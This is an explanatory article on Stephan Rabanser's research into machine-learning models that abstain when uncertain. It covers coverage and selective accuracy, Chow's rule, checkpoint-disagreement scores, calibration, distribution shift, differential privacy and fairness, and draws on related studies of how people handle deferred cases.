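# Stephan Rabanser on models that abstain when uncertain

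## What Rabanser argues and how abstention works

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model leaves some inputs unanswered. An ordinary classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, labels every input, even a blurred scan or a loan application unlike any in its training data. A selective classifier gives each label a confidence score and abstains (withholds the label) when the score is too low. The case can then go to a person or a stronger model, a step researchers call deferral.

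Stephan Rabanser has built his research around models that abstain when uncertain. He did his PhD at the University of Toronto under Nicolas Papernot and is now a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, where he works with Arvind Narayanan and Matthew Salganik, according to the notice for his *CSE DSI Machine Learning Seminar* (2026) at the University of Minnesota. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), he calls selective prediction "a cornerstone of trustworthy machine learning". He also claims there that the way a model changes during training provides good evidence about where the finished model will err.

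### The argument from dependence

Research on trustworthy machine learning has split into the subfields of robustness (continuing to work when the data change or an adversary tampers with them), fairness, interpretability and privacy. Rabanser argues that all of them depend on "knowing the limits of a model's predictions". In his view, a system that cannot signal when it is likely to be wrong is not truly robust, safe or accountable.

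He illustrates this more than he proves it, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Even a robust model will fail on some unfamiliar inputs, and without a warning its user cannot tell those answers from the sound ones. For safety, the warning must come before anyone acts: a diagnostic model that is uncertain whether a tumour is benign should send the scan to a radiologist. Anyone who later has to account for a decision needs to know whether there were grounds for doubt at the time.

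The next step is to get the signal. Uncertainty estimates supply it, as numbers that should be high where errors are likely. A number on its own changes nothing, though, so the last step is a rule for acting on it. If the estimated chance of error exceeds a tolerance that the user has set, the model abstains and the case goes elsewhere. Rabanser says this turns raw uncertainty into "concrete, auditable decision rules". The word "auditable" matters here. An outsider with the logged scores and the threshold can check whether the system abstained when it should have, and whether the answers it did give were right as often as the scores implied. (This presupposes honest scores. Rabanser shows later in the thesis that an operator can fake uncertainty in order to turn chosen people away.)

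The argument mostly holds for fallible models whose wrong answers look just like their right ones, but it goes too far as a claim about every subfield. Privacy is the clearest exception, since a hospital can train a model that reveals almost nothing about any one patient but gives no hint of when its diagnoses are wrong. Robustness doesn't strictly require such a warning either, if the model's error rate stays low enough for the job in all the conditions where it will be used. The argument still supports a narrower but important claim, that someone needs advance warning of errors that are serious and hard to spot from outside.

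### Coverage, selective accuracy and calibration

Formally, a selective predictor has two parts, a classifier *f* and a confidence score *s*. For an input *x* and a threshold *τ*:

- if *s(x)* ≥ *τ*, return the label *f(x)*;
- otherwise, abstain.

(Rabanser writes the score as an uncertainty, so his inequality is reversed.) The simplest choice of *s* is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any label. It needs no extra computation, but it tends to be too high on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs, which matter most.

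Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs only:

coverage = P(model answers)

selective accuracy = P(model answers and is right) / P(model answers)

Suppose a model would label 860 of 1,000 scans correctly if it had to answer them all. With a threshold, it answers 800 and gets 760 right, so coverage is 80% and selective accuracy is 95%, up from 86%. But 100 of the 200 withheld labels were correct. Coverage and selective accuracy mean little without each other, because a model can reach 100% selective accuracy by answering one easy scan correctly and abstaining on the other 999.

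Calibration is a different property, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Calibration alone is not enough to make abstention work. A model that gave all of the 1,000 scans 86% confidence would be calibrated on average, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which ones to withhold.

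### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold go? The standard answer dates from 1957 and carries the name of its author, C. K. Chow. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1, and an abstention cost a fixed amount *c*. If the model's confidence *p* is the true probability that its answer is right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and abstaining costs *c*. Answering is the cheaper option, or at least no dearer, when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, so the rule is to answer only when

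*p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

Take *c* = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 0.8, and three inputs with confidences of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60.

| Confidence | Expected cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.20 | answer |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | abstain |

Following the rule gives an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40. Answering all three gives 0.60, and so does abstaining on all three, because each abstention also carries a penalty.

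The rule depends on two inputs, the model's confidence *p* and the cost of abstaining *c*. If answers given at *p* = 0.85 are right only 70% of the time, each has an expected cost of 0.30, and the model should have abstained. Chow's model takes *c* as given, a single number that covers everything that happens to a case after the model abstains. Whether abstention is worthwhile depends a good deal on what that number includes.

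### Why not just report the probability?

A model that can estimate its uncertainty doesn't have to abstain. It could give its answer with the probability that it is correct and let the user decide. Rabanser's example of a self-driving car in fog is closer to this than to abstention, since the car responds to uncertainty by slowing down and cannot simply decline to drive.

His public framing is also broader than the thesis statement. Princeton announced a talk by him, *Living with Uncertainty*, for 10 February 2026. In the abstract he calls systems that "don't know what they don't know" the most dangerous kind, and he lists selective abstention alongside other tools such as ensembles (comparing the answers of several models) and conformal prediction (returning a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate). He writes that the aim is to acknowledge uncertainty clearly and "decide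 wisely despite it". He cites weather forecasting as a field that handles uncertainty well, and forecasters mostly report probabilities. The abstract shows only what he planned to argue. He may have given a different talk, because Princeton also lists one on his agent research, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, for the same date, time and room.

The best direct comparison of the two approaches comes from an economics paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers first measured how often people were right after seeing each level of AI probability. They used the results to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI, then tested all five.

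When the AI was confident, people who saw its probability did worse than the AI alone, because they gave too much weight to their own hunches. The best policy therefore let the AI decide the confident cases and passed the uncertain ones to people together with the AI's probability. But passing on the uncertain cases without any AI input did almost exactly as well, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. A probability near 50% is of little use to a fact-checker, so a model that abstains when uncertain withholds only its least useful information.

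The result reversed when a person had to make every decision, as a law or a newsroom might require. Showing the AI's probability on every statement then clearly beat showing nothing, and a crude three-level signal did about as well as the exact figure. So abstention is competitive with reporting probabilities when the model may decide the remaining cases alone, but when it only advises, showing nothing on any statement loses the benefit of its confident answers.

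Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy still sent a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. On this task, at least, deferring to people improves accuracy less when the model is better.

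### What people do with deferred cases

Researchers have usually tested deferral by collecting answers from people working without AI, then assuming that the same people would give the same answers to the cases a model hands over. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of that assumption, using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The task is to say whether an animal is present. Handing volunteers only the least certain 1% of images would cut their work from 302 hours a month to about 3.

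The 198 participants each labelled 80 images that the model had deferred, and only the accompanying message varied. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with a note that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the note as a sign of a hard image and looked more carefully. Adding the AI's own guess did harm. On images that the model had got wrong, people who saw only its guess were right just 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. This favours withholding a doubtful answer over showing it, though participants saw a bare label and no probability.

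In the same data, when people couldn't see the AI's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the images that the model classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, so the images the model got wrong were harder for people too. Deferral helps when people are good at the cases the model gets wrong, and a confidence score doesn't guarantee that.

Medicine gives a harder test. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians to treat written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can stem from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any mix of them. Each clinician handled three cases unaided and then six with AI. One randomly chosen group saw every AI prediction. For the other group the system withheld all the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed the message that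 "the model defers to you". No real system picks out its own errors that well, so this was a generous trial of abstention. On the conditions where the system had predictions to withhold, the results were:

| | Unaided | Wrong AI predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

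Withholding the bad predictions removed the needless treatments they had caused but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. In an exploratory breakdown, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians new to AI tools and by 2 among those who had used them. Training might therefore help, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

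The unaided cases always came first, so fatigue could account for part of the rise in missed treatments. That rise was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in this illness.

Deferral itself can change Chow's *c*. If the only harm in deferring is that the clinician may err, *c* is the clinician's error rate. For a clinician who is right 62% of the time, *c* is 0.38, and the model should answer whenever its confidence reaches 0.62. If deferral lowers the clinician's accuracy to 55%, *c* rises to 0.45 and the threshold drops to 0.55. A hospital that set its threshold from records of unaided clinicians would then have the model abstain too often.

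Constant answering still isn't safe. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's readiness to suspend judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right. A model that always answers can therefore stop people from abstaining when doing so might have caught its mistakes. This supports Rabanser's argument, though his thesis doesn't make the point.

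Abstaining also changes how people treat the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal-finance decisions. For some of them, the AI withheld advice on two random decisions, so that abstaining could not improve the quality of the rest. Among people who rated their financial skill highly, acceptance of later advice was 53.3% when the AI had abstained and 38.2% when it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

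Abstention helped the self-rated experts mostly by preventing a decline. When their first answer was wrong, those who got advice every time followed it 57% of the time early on but 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes abstained showed no such decline and reported less mental effort. People's belief in their own skill predicted the effect, but their actual skill did not. Chow's rule scores each case separately and doesn't account for these effects, so a threshold that is right for a single case may still be wrong for someone working through a whole series.

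## Ranking likely errors: checkpoints, calibration and changed data

Whatever the threshold, abstention helps only if the model tends to abstain on inputs it would get wrong. The finished model's confidence identifies these inputs imperfectly, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong label. Rabanser instead looks at how the predicted label changed during training.

### Disagreement between checkpoints

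A neural network learns through many small adjustments, and engineers routinely save copies of it along the way, known as checkpoints. Each one is a working classifier, though the early ones are poor. Rabanser uses them in four steps:

1. Run the new input through all *T* checkpoints, the last of which is the finished model.
2. For each checkpoint *t*, set *a*ₜ = 1 if its label differs from the finished model's, and 0 if it agrees.
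3. Multiply by a weight *v*ₜ = (*t*/*T*)ᵏ, so that late disagreements count for more.
4. Add up the results, and abstain if the total exceeds a threshold.

The score is therefore

*g(x)* = Σₜ *v*ₜ *a*ₜ(*x*),

where a high value means doubt, the reverse of a confidence score. Suppose there are ten checkpoints and *k* = 2. One scan has a different label at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3, and scores 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. Another has a different label at checkpoints 2, 8 and 9, and scores 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.49. With a threshold of 1 the model labels the first scan and abstains on the second, although each had three disagreements. (For a model that predicts a number, such as a house price, *a*ₜ is the distance between the checkpoint's prediction and the final one.)

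*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) described the first version of the method, which tracked when the disagreements stopped. That moment varies a lot between training runs, and the weighted sum ranked errors better on every dataset in the thesis.

Earlier research had found that networks learn easy training examples early and hard ones late. Rabanser hypothesized that the same holds for inputs outside the training set, which would explain why disagreement during training predicts error. His measurements support this hypothesis. Disagreement soon died away on test images that the finished model classified correctly, but stayed high for much of the training on the ones it got wrong.

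He also gives a theoretical reason. Training on random batches of data keeps moving the network between settings that fit the data about equally well. If those settings produce different labels for an input, the data do not determine the answer, either because the input is ambiguous or because the training set held too little like it. This reasoning fails when training converges so firmly that the late checkpoints are nearly identical. The formula also cannot distinguish a mistake that appears in the first checkpoint and never changes from a correct answer that never changes, because both score zero.

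The main alternative to using checkpoints is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Ten networks require ten training runs, plus ten passes for every new input. Checkpoints come from a single run, but each one takes up storage and needs its own pass. Rabanser found that ten checkpoints were enough if the model abstains on no more than 30–50% of inputs, and that 25 to 50 worked better over the full range of abstention rates. His listed settings for the main image experiments use far more, with 1,600 checkpoints for some datasets. Because the method saves computation only in training, a hospital that trains a model once and then runs it on millions of scans would save little. Anyone who downloads a finished model without its checkpoints cannot use the method.

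### How close the scores come to a perfect ranking

To judge a ranking, it helps to know the best result that any ranking could achieve. Take a model that labels a share *a* of all inputs correctly, and let it answer only a share *c*. If *c* is no larger than *a*, it could in principle answer only inputs that it gets right, for a selective accuracy of 100%. If *c* is larger, there aren't enough right answers to go round. Even when the answered set includes all of them, they make up only *a*/*c* of it. Hence

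selective accuracy at coverage *c* ≤ min(1, *a*/*c*).

The distance between this ceiling and the accuracy a model really achieves is its selective classification gap.

Rabanser tested the method on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, using a ResNet-50 network. The network's accuracy was 77.0% at full coverage, when it labeled every photograph, so its highest possible accuracy at 90% coverage is 0.77/0.90, or 85.6%. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy figures. If a model withheld labels at random, 23 of every 100 labels it gave would be wrong.

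| Ranking by | Selective accuracy at 90% coverage | Gap | Wrong labels per 100 withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (the highest label probability) | 79.2% | 6.4 points | 43 |
| Deep ensemble | 81.2% | 4.4 points | 61 |
| Checkpoints | 81.4% | 4.2 points | 63 |
| Ensemble and checkpoints combined | 82.1% | 3.5 points | 69 |

The best method withheld 31 correct labels in every 100. The gap between the combined method and the ceiling also widens as coverage falls, before narrowing again. At 80% coverage, the combined method reached 86.0%, against a ceiling of 96.3%.

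These figures deserve less weight than they seem to. Rabanser ran the same comparison on CIFAR-100 with a smaller network, ResNet-18. At each coverage level from 90% down to 30%, all the methods are more accurate on the larger network by the same amount (exactly 1.0 point at 90%, 80% and 70%), and the standard deviations are identical for the two networks. Separately trained networks would hardly ever match so closely, and he offers no explanation beside the table, so the two sets of results can't count as independent tests.

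The ResNet-18 results, on four image datasets, are less favorable to checkpoints. At 90% coverage, checkpoints beat softmax confidence on all four by 0.1 to 2.2 points but trailed the ensemble on three. Rabanser stopped training early where necessary so that every method started from the same full-coverage accuracy. That is the right way to isolate ranking, but it removes a practical advantage of ensembles, whose averaged answers are often more accurate. Checkpoints are useful because they do nearly as well as an ensemble after only one training run.

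Rabanser followed earlier researchers in setting the thresholds on the test data, which is impossible in deployment, where incoming cases have no labels. To check whether this mattered, he split the test set in half five times, chose thresholds on one half and measured accuracy on the other. He also tried choosing thresholds on held-out training data. Both sets of results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, but this is reassuring only when new data resemble the data used to choose the thresholds.

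### Five sources of the gap

No score could close the gap entirely. A model that predicts fair coin tosses is right half the time, so the ceiling at 50% coverage is 100% accuracy, but there is no way to know in advance which predictions will be right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trace the gap to five sources in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, the paper version of a thesis chapter.

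| Source | What goes wrong | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input does not determine the answer, or people label it inconsistently | Several labels per example; relabelling or removing ambiguous examples |
| Approximation error | The network is too simple to learn the best rule | A larger or pretrained network; training it to imitate a stronger one |
| Ranking error | Some wrong answers score above right ones | Ensembles; a small extra network trained to predict errors |
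| Statistical noise | A small sample makes the threshold and the measured accuracy unreliable | More validation data (four times as much halves the error) |
| Optimisation error and distribution shift | Training stops short of the best fit, or the data in use differ from the training data | Longer training; adapting the model to the new data |

The ranking error at coverage *c* is the model's accuracy on the share *c* of inputs it is most likely to get right, minus its accuracy on the inputs it actually answers.

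Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of such terms, and they call this sum an "error budget". The bound is weaker than that name suggests. In their two-label version, the approximation term compares the chance that the model's answer is right with the chance that the true label is 1. If the true label is certainly 0 and the model answers 0, the term takes its largest possible value even though the model has made no error.

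Comparing the model with the best possible classifier instead would fix the bound but make its ranking term unnecessary. The first two terms would then add up to the model's whole error rate on the inputs it answers, which is never smaller than the gap. The five sources are still sensible places to look for problems, but the formula doesn't show how much of the gap each one causes.

The experiments are better evidence. The gap was larger on images that human labellers disagreed about, and for weaker networks. Averaged over all coverage levels on CIFAR-100, it was 0.086 for a small network, 0.033 for ResNet-18 and 0.031 for a much wider network. Part of this narrowing may come from better ranking, since stronger networks usually also have better confidence scores. Rabanser acknowledges that this makes it hard to attribute the gap to a single source.

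### Calibration and ranking

Developers often respond to unreliable confidence scores by recalibrating the model. This can make confidence match accuracy without improving the choice of which cases to abstain on, as with the earlier model that gave every scan 86% confidence. A badly calibrated score can also rank cases perfectly. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 scans correctly, and reports 99% confidence on those and 95% on the rest. Its calibration is poor, but a threshold of 97% separates all the correct labels from the incorrect ones.

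Most recalibration methods work on the finished scores and are monotone, meaning they never reverse the order of two inputs. The top 90% of scans are therefore the same before and after recalibration, so selective accuracy is unchanged at 90% coverage, and the same holds at any other coverage. Recalibration is still useful for placing the threshold, because Chow's rule requires confidence to equal the true chance of being right.

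The most popular method, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. A network computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by one number, *T*. With two labels, confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the order of the inputs cannot change. With three or more it can, as an example from Rabanser shows:

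| Raw scores for three labels | Confidence at *T* = 1 | Confidence at *T* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

For the first input, two labels score moderately below the top one. For the second, one label scores almost as high as the top one and another scores far below it. Raising the temperature shifts probability towards the lower-scoring labels. In this case the top label's probability falls more for the first input, so the two inputs swap places in the ranking.

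Rabanser argues that swaps are vanishingly rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't follow, because a pair swaps whenever the temperature at which its confidences are equal lies between 1 and the chosen temperature, and his own example doesn't need finely tuned numbers. Rabanser writes in the thesis summary that monotone calibration "cannot reduce the gap", while he and Papernot write more cautiously in their abstract that it "rarely alters" the ranking. They also note that other researchers have found temperature scaling helpful for selective prediction.

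Rabanser compared four approaches on CIFAR-100, including self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of doubtful examples during training. In the table, the gap is the average over all coverage levels. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

| | Small network: gap | Small network: calibration error | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: calibration error |
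|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

In the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training had much worse calibration than temperature scaling but a smaller gap. The practical claim therefore holds on these image tasks, even though the argument for it is loose. The ensemble had the smallest gap, but some of its advantage may come from more accurate predictions, because self-adaptive training and ensembles change the predictions as well as their order. Rabanser did not include the checkpoint method in this comparison.

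He also describes a way to check whether a model's ranking can be improved. A small second network learns to predict, from the model's internal features, which answers will be wrong. If it predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does, the features contain useful information that the confidence score doesn't capture. On CIFAR-100, the second network predicted errors considerably better than softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but only slightly better than the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, an easier benchmark with ten categories, it was only slightly better than any of them.

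### When the data change

All of this assumes that new inputs resemble the training data. Rabanser tested what happens when they don't by giving a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 photographs copies corrupted in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and heavy compression. The gap grew from 0.004 on clean images to about 0.1 at the most severe level of corruption. He also tested a tumour-detection model on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data, and reports that the shift contributed substantially to the gap there too.

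Models are expected to lose accuracy on damaged images. The widening gap is a further problem because it means abstention has become worse at catching errors just as they become more common. A threshold tuned on clean images does not catch wrong answers that keep their high confidence.

These experiments ranked inputs by softmax confidence, so they don't show how well checkpoint disagreement would rank them. Rabanser found that checkpoint disagreement could distinguish ordinary CIFAR images from photographs of house numbers and from images altered to fool the network, but he calls this evidence preliminary. Detecting images of unfamiliar subjects is also easier than ranking errors among blurred images of familiar ones.

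Another option is to test the whole batch of new data before relying on the model at all. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget et al., 2025), which Rabanser co-wrote, proposes a way to do this when the model's provider has a labelled test set but the user has only unlabelled data from the new setting. The filter compares the model's outputs on the two sets and tests statistically whether accuracy on the user's data has fallen by more than an agreed margin. If test accuracy was 90% and the margin is 3 points, the filter returns "suitable" if there is strong evidence that accuracy is still at least 87%, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

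According to Rabanser's summary of the experiments, the filter reliably flags losses of accuracy caused by covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. No test based on the model's outputs can detect a loss of accuracy when only the right answers change. If doctors revised the definition of a disease while the scans stayed the same, for example, the model's outputs would be identical before and after. A user who suspects such a change needs at least a few newly labelled cases.

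## Privacy, fairness and accountability

A hospital that trains a model on patient records has to consider privacy as well as accuracy, because neural networks can memorise individual records and attackers can sometimes extract them. The standard protection, differential privacy, adds randomness to training. Rabanser devotes a chapter of his thesis to its effect on abstention.

### Abstaining under differential privacy

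Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

P(*M(D)* ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M(D′)* ∈ *S*) + δ.

One record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε), apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 20 at ε = 3 and 1,100 at ε = 7.

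Ordinary training adjusts the network after each batch of examples by following a gradient, the direction that reduces its errors fastest. Private training changes this in three ways:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
2. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that exceed a fixed length, so that no single record can move the network far.
3. It adds random noise in proportion to that length before adjusting the network.

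The noise hides any influence a single record still has. It also hides rare patterns, because a pattern that appears in only one or two records is hard to distinguish from those people's private information.

Rabanser uses a dataset with 1,000 clustered points of one class and a single distant point of another to show how differential privacy affects confidence. Without privacy, the model labels the distant point correctly. At ε = 7, 3 and 1, it mislabels the point, and its confidence in the wrong label grows as privacy gets stronger. The three private models are equally accurate, but a confidence threshold is less likely to catch the error as privacy increases.

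Abstention can also weaken privacy if the method uses the training records again. Calculations that use only the output of a private procedure do not weaken its guarantee. The guarantee covers every checkpoint saved during training, so comparing the labels from different checkpoints loses no further privacy. The same is true of softmax confidence, so checkpoints have this advantage over ensembles but not over every rival method. If the hospital chooses the abstention threshold using other patients' records, the training guarantee does not protect those patients.

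An ensemble trains several networks on the same records, and each training run reveals a little more about them. With *m* networks, the total privacy loss ε is roughly √*m* times the ε of each. An ensemble of five therefore has about 2.2 times the privacy loss of a single network, unless each network is trained under a stricter limit. Keeping the total at ε = 1 limits each network to about 0.45, which requires more noise. Rabanser also tried giving each network its own share of the data, so that no two networks used the same records. Each network then had less to learn from, and the ensemble was less accurate and worse at abstaining.

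### Separating abstention from accuracy

Researchers often summarise a selective classifier by the area under its curve of selective accuracy against coverage. This is misleading when noise also lowers the model's accuracy. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and abstains at random. Its selective accuracy is 90% at every coverage, so its area is 0.90. Another model is only 50% accurate but ranks its answers perfectly, which gives an area of about 0.85. The first model scores higher even though its abstentions are no better than chance at removing errors.

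The usual remedy is to stop the better model's training early so that both start from the same accuracy. But private training uses up its privacy budget step by step, so a model that stops early has a stricter guarantee than the one the researcher meant to test. Rabanser instead measures each model against the perfect ranking for its own accuracy. His accuracy-normalised score is the selective classification gap averaged over all coverage levels:

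score = ∫₀¹ [min(1, *a*/*c*) − acc(*c*)] d*c*,

where *a* is accuracy at full coverage and acc(*c*) is selective accuracy at coverage *c*. Lower is better. The model with the perfect ranking now scores 0, and the one that withholds at random scores 0.095.

Rabanser trained ResNet-18 networks on four sets of images: clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and the ten categories of CIFAR-10. He ran each experiment five times. In one comparison, he measured how many inputs a private model can answer while matching the accuracy of a non-private model that answers all of them.

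| Images | Checkpoints, ε = 7 | Checkpoints, ε = 3 | Checkpoints, ε = 1 | Softmax, ε = 1 | Ensemble, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 86% | 84% | 73% | 65% | 61% |
| House numbers | 78% | 72% | 59% | 49% | 22% |
| Traffic signs | 93% | 83% | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 20% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

On the first three datasets, the checkpoint method recovered the lost accuracy at ε = 7 or 3 by abstaining on between 7% and 28% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, it had to abstain on about three-quarters of inputs even at ε = 7. Among the five methods compared, it had the highest coverage or tied for it in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was CIFAR-10 at ε = 7, where softmax confidence reached 29% coverage, a lead small enough to be chance.

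The accuracy-normalised scores favour checkpoints too:

| Images | Softmax: no privacy | Softmax: ε = 1 | Ensemble: no privacy | Ensemble: ε = 1 | Checkpoints: no privacy | Checkpoints: ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.032 |
| House numbers | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0.027 |
| Traffic signs | 0.001 | 0.109 | 0.001 | 0.127 | 0.011 | 0.062 |
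| CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.205 | 0.007 | 0.222 | 0.009 | 0.152 |

Without privacy, the ensemble matched or beat softmax confidence on every dataset. At ε = 1 it was worse on three of the four.

Rabanser concludes that privacy harms abstention beyond the loss of accuracy. His score isn't enough to show this, because it also depends on accuracy. A model that abstains at random scores −*a* ln *a*, which is 0.095 for a 90% accurate model but 0.347 for a 50% accurate one. Some of the increase from left to right in the table would therefore appear even if the rankings were no worse. Comparisons at the same ε are more reliable, though not perfect, since an ensemble that divides its privacy budget may also be less accurate. They support the narrower conclusion that, for someone who needs strong privacy anyway, checkpoints were the best method he tried.

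### Unequal abstention

Private training hides rare patterns, which often belong to small groups of people. Rabanser cites earlier research showing that private training reduces accuracy more for underrepresented groups, and acknowledges that he did not carefully investigate fairness beyond unequal class sizes.

The thesis treats fairness as one of the values at stake in trustworthy machine learning, as something an operator can harm by misusing abstention, and as a subject for future work, but it has no chapter on fairness. In the introduction, Rabanser suggests that a loan model could defer borderline applicants to an analyst, reducing the risk of unjust denials for people with unusual profiles. This works only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong about those people.

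In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed on five datasets that letting a model abstain when uncertain can widen accuracy gaps between groups. One dataset uses chest X-rays to test whether a model can detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then confidently clears patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may not have been diagnosed yet.

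Suppose the model is right about 60 of 100 such patients. If the threshold makes it withhold 40 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, 20 of each remain. Accuracy for this group falls from 60% to 50%, even though accuracy over all patients may rise.

Something similar happened when a model identified hair colour in celebrity photographs. As the model abstained more, accuracy rose overall but fell for the group on which it had been least accurate. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but by different amounts. When overall coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

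Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but distributed them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse for the worst group. Training for similar accuracy in every group before adding abstention was a partial remedy, and abstaining then helped every group. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

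More recent models have the same problem. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify images by matching them with text descriptions. They measured confidence as the difference between the top two raw scores, and set a single threshold for 80% coverage on photographs of birds against land or water. Coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below overall coverage. The confidence score partly reflected whether the bird matched its background, so a waterbird on land could get a low score.

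Using only the top raw score reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate on answered images by about 2 points. On a second dataset, with objects in six kinds of setting, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one of the models, mixing random noise into the original score would have done at least as well on both the shortfall and errors. An operator can't assume a score that spreads abstentions evenly on one dataset will do so on another.

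Sahoo and colleagues prove that all groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. Equal coverage is therefore a questionable goal when one group's cases really are harder. A score that ranks errors well should be lower for that group, and forcing the score to be equal across groups would mean answering more cases that the model gets wrong.

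*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports abstention rates for models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. With a target rate of 20%, the models abstained at rates of 19–22% for all gender groups, but the rates rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper attributes the increase with age to difficulty and does not treat it as unfair. Whether it is unfair also depends on what happens to students when the model abstains, which the rates don't measure. In medical imaging, the established fairness benchmarks do not cover deferral, according to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026).

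### Remedies and the law

One remedy is to abstain when a prediction looks unfair, as well as when it is uncertain. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, describe a system that first looks for suspicious patterns. For example, a model might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with one. If a new case fits such a pattern, the system compares outcomes for similar people inside and outside a favoured group, such as white men. It then acts as follows:

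| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Looks fair | Give the label | Abstain |
| Looks unfair | Abstain and show the reviewer why | Reverse the label |

This reduced group differences in error rates and favourable decisions among the answered cases. The reasons are useful because a reviewer who sees only "uncertain" has no cause to suspect discrimination. Reversing labels is harder to defend. Lenders and colleagues argue that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong, but with two labels and calibrated confidence, even a prediction with 55% confidence is more likely right than wrong. Reversal makes sense if the model is overconfident about that group or the recorded outcomes are biased, but the human reviewer should judge whether either is true, and reversal bypasses the reviewer.

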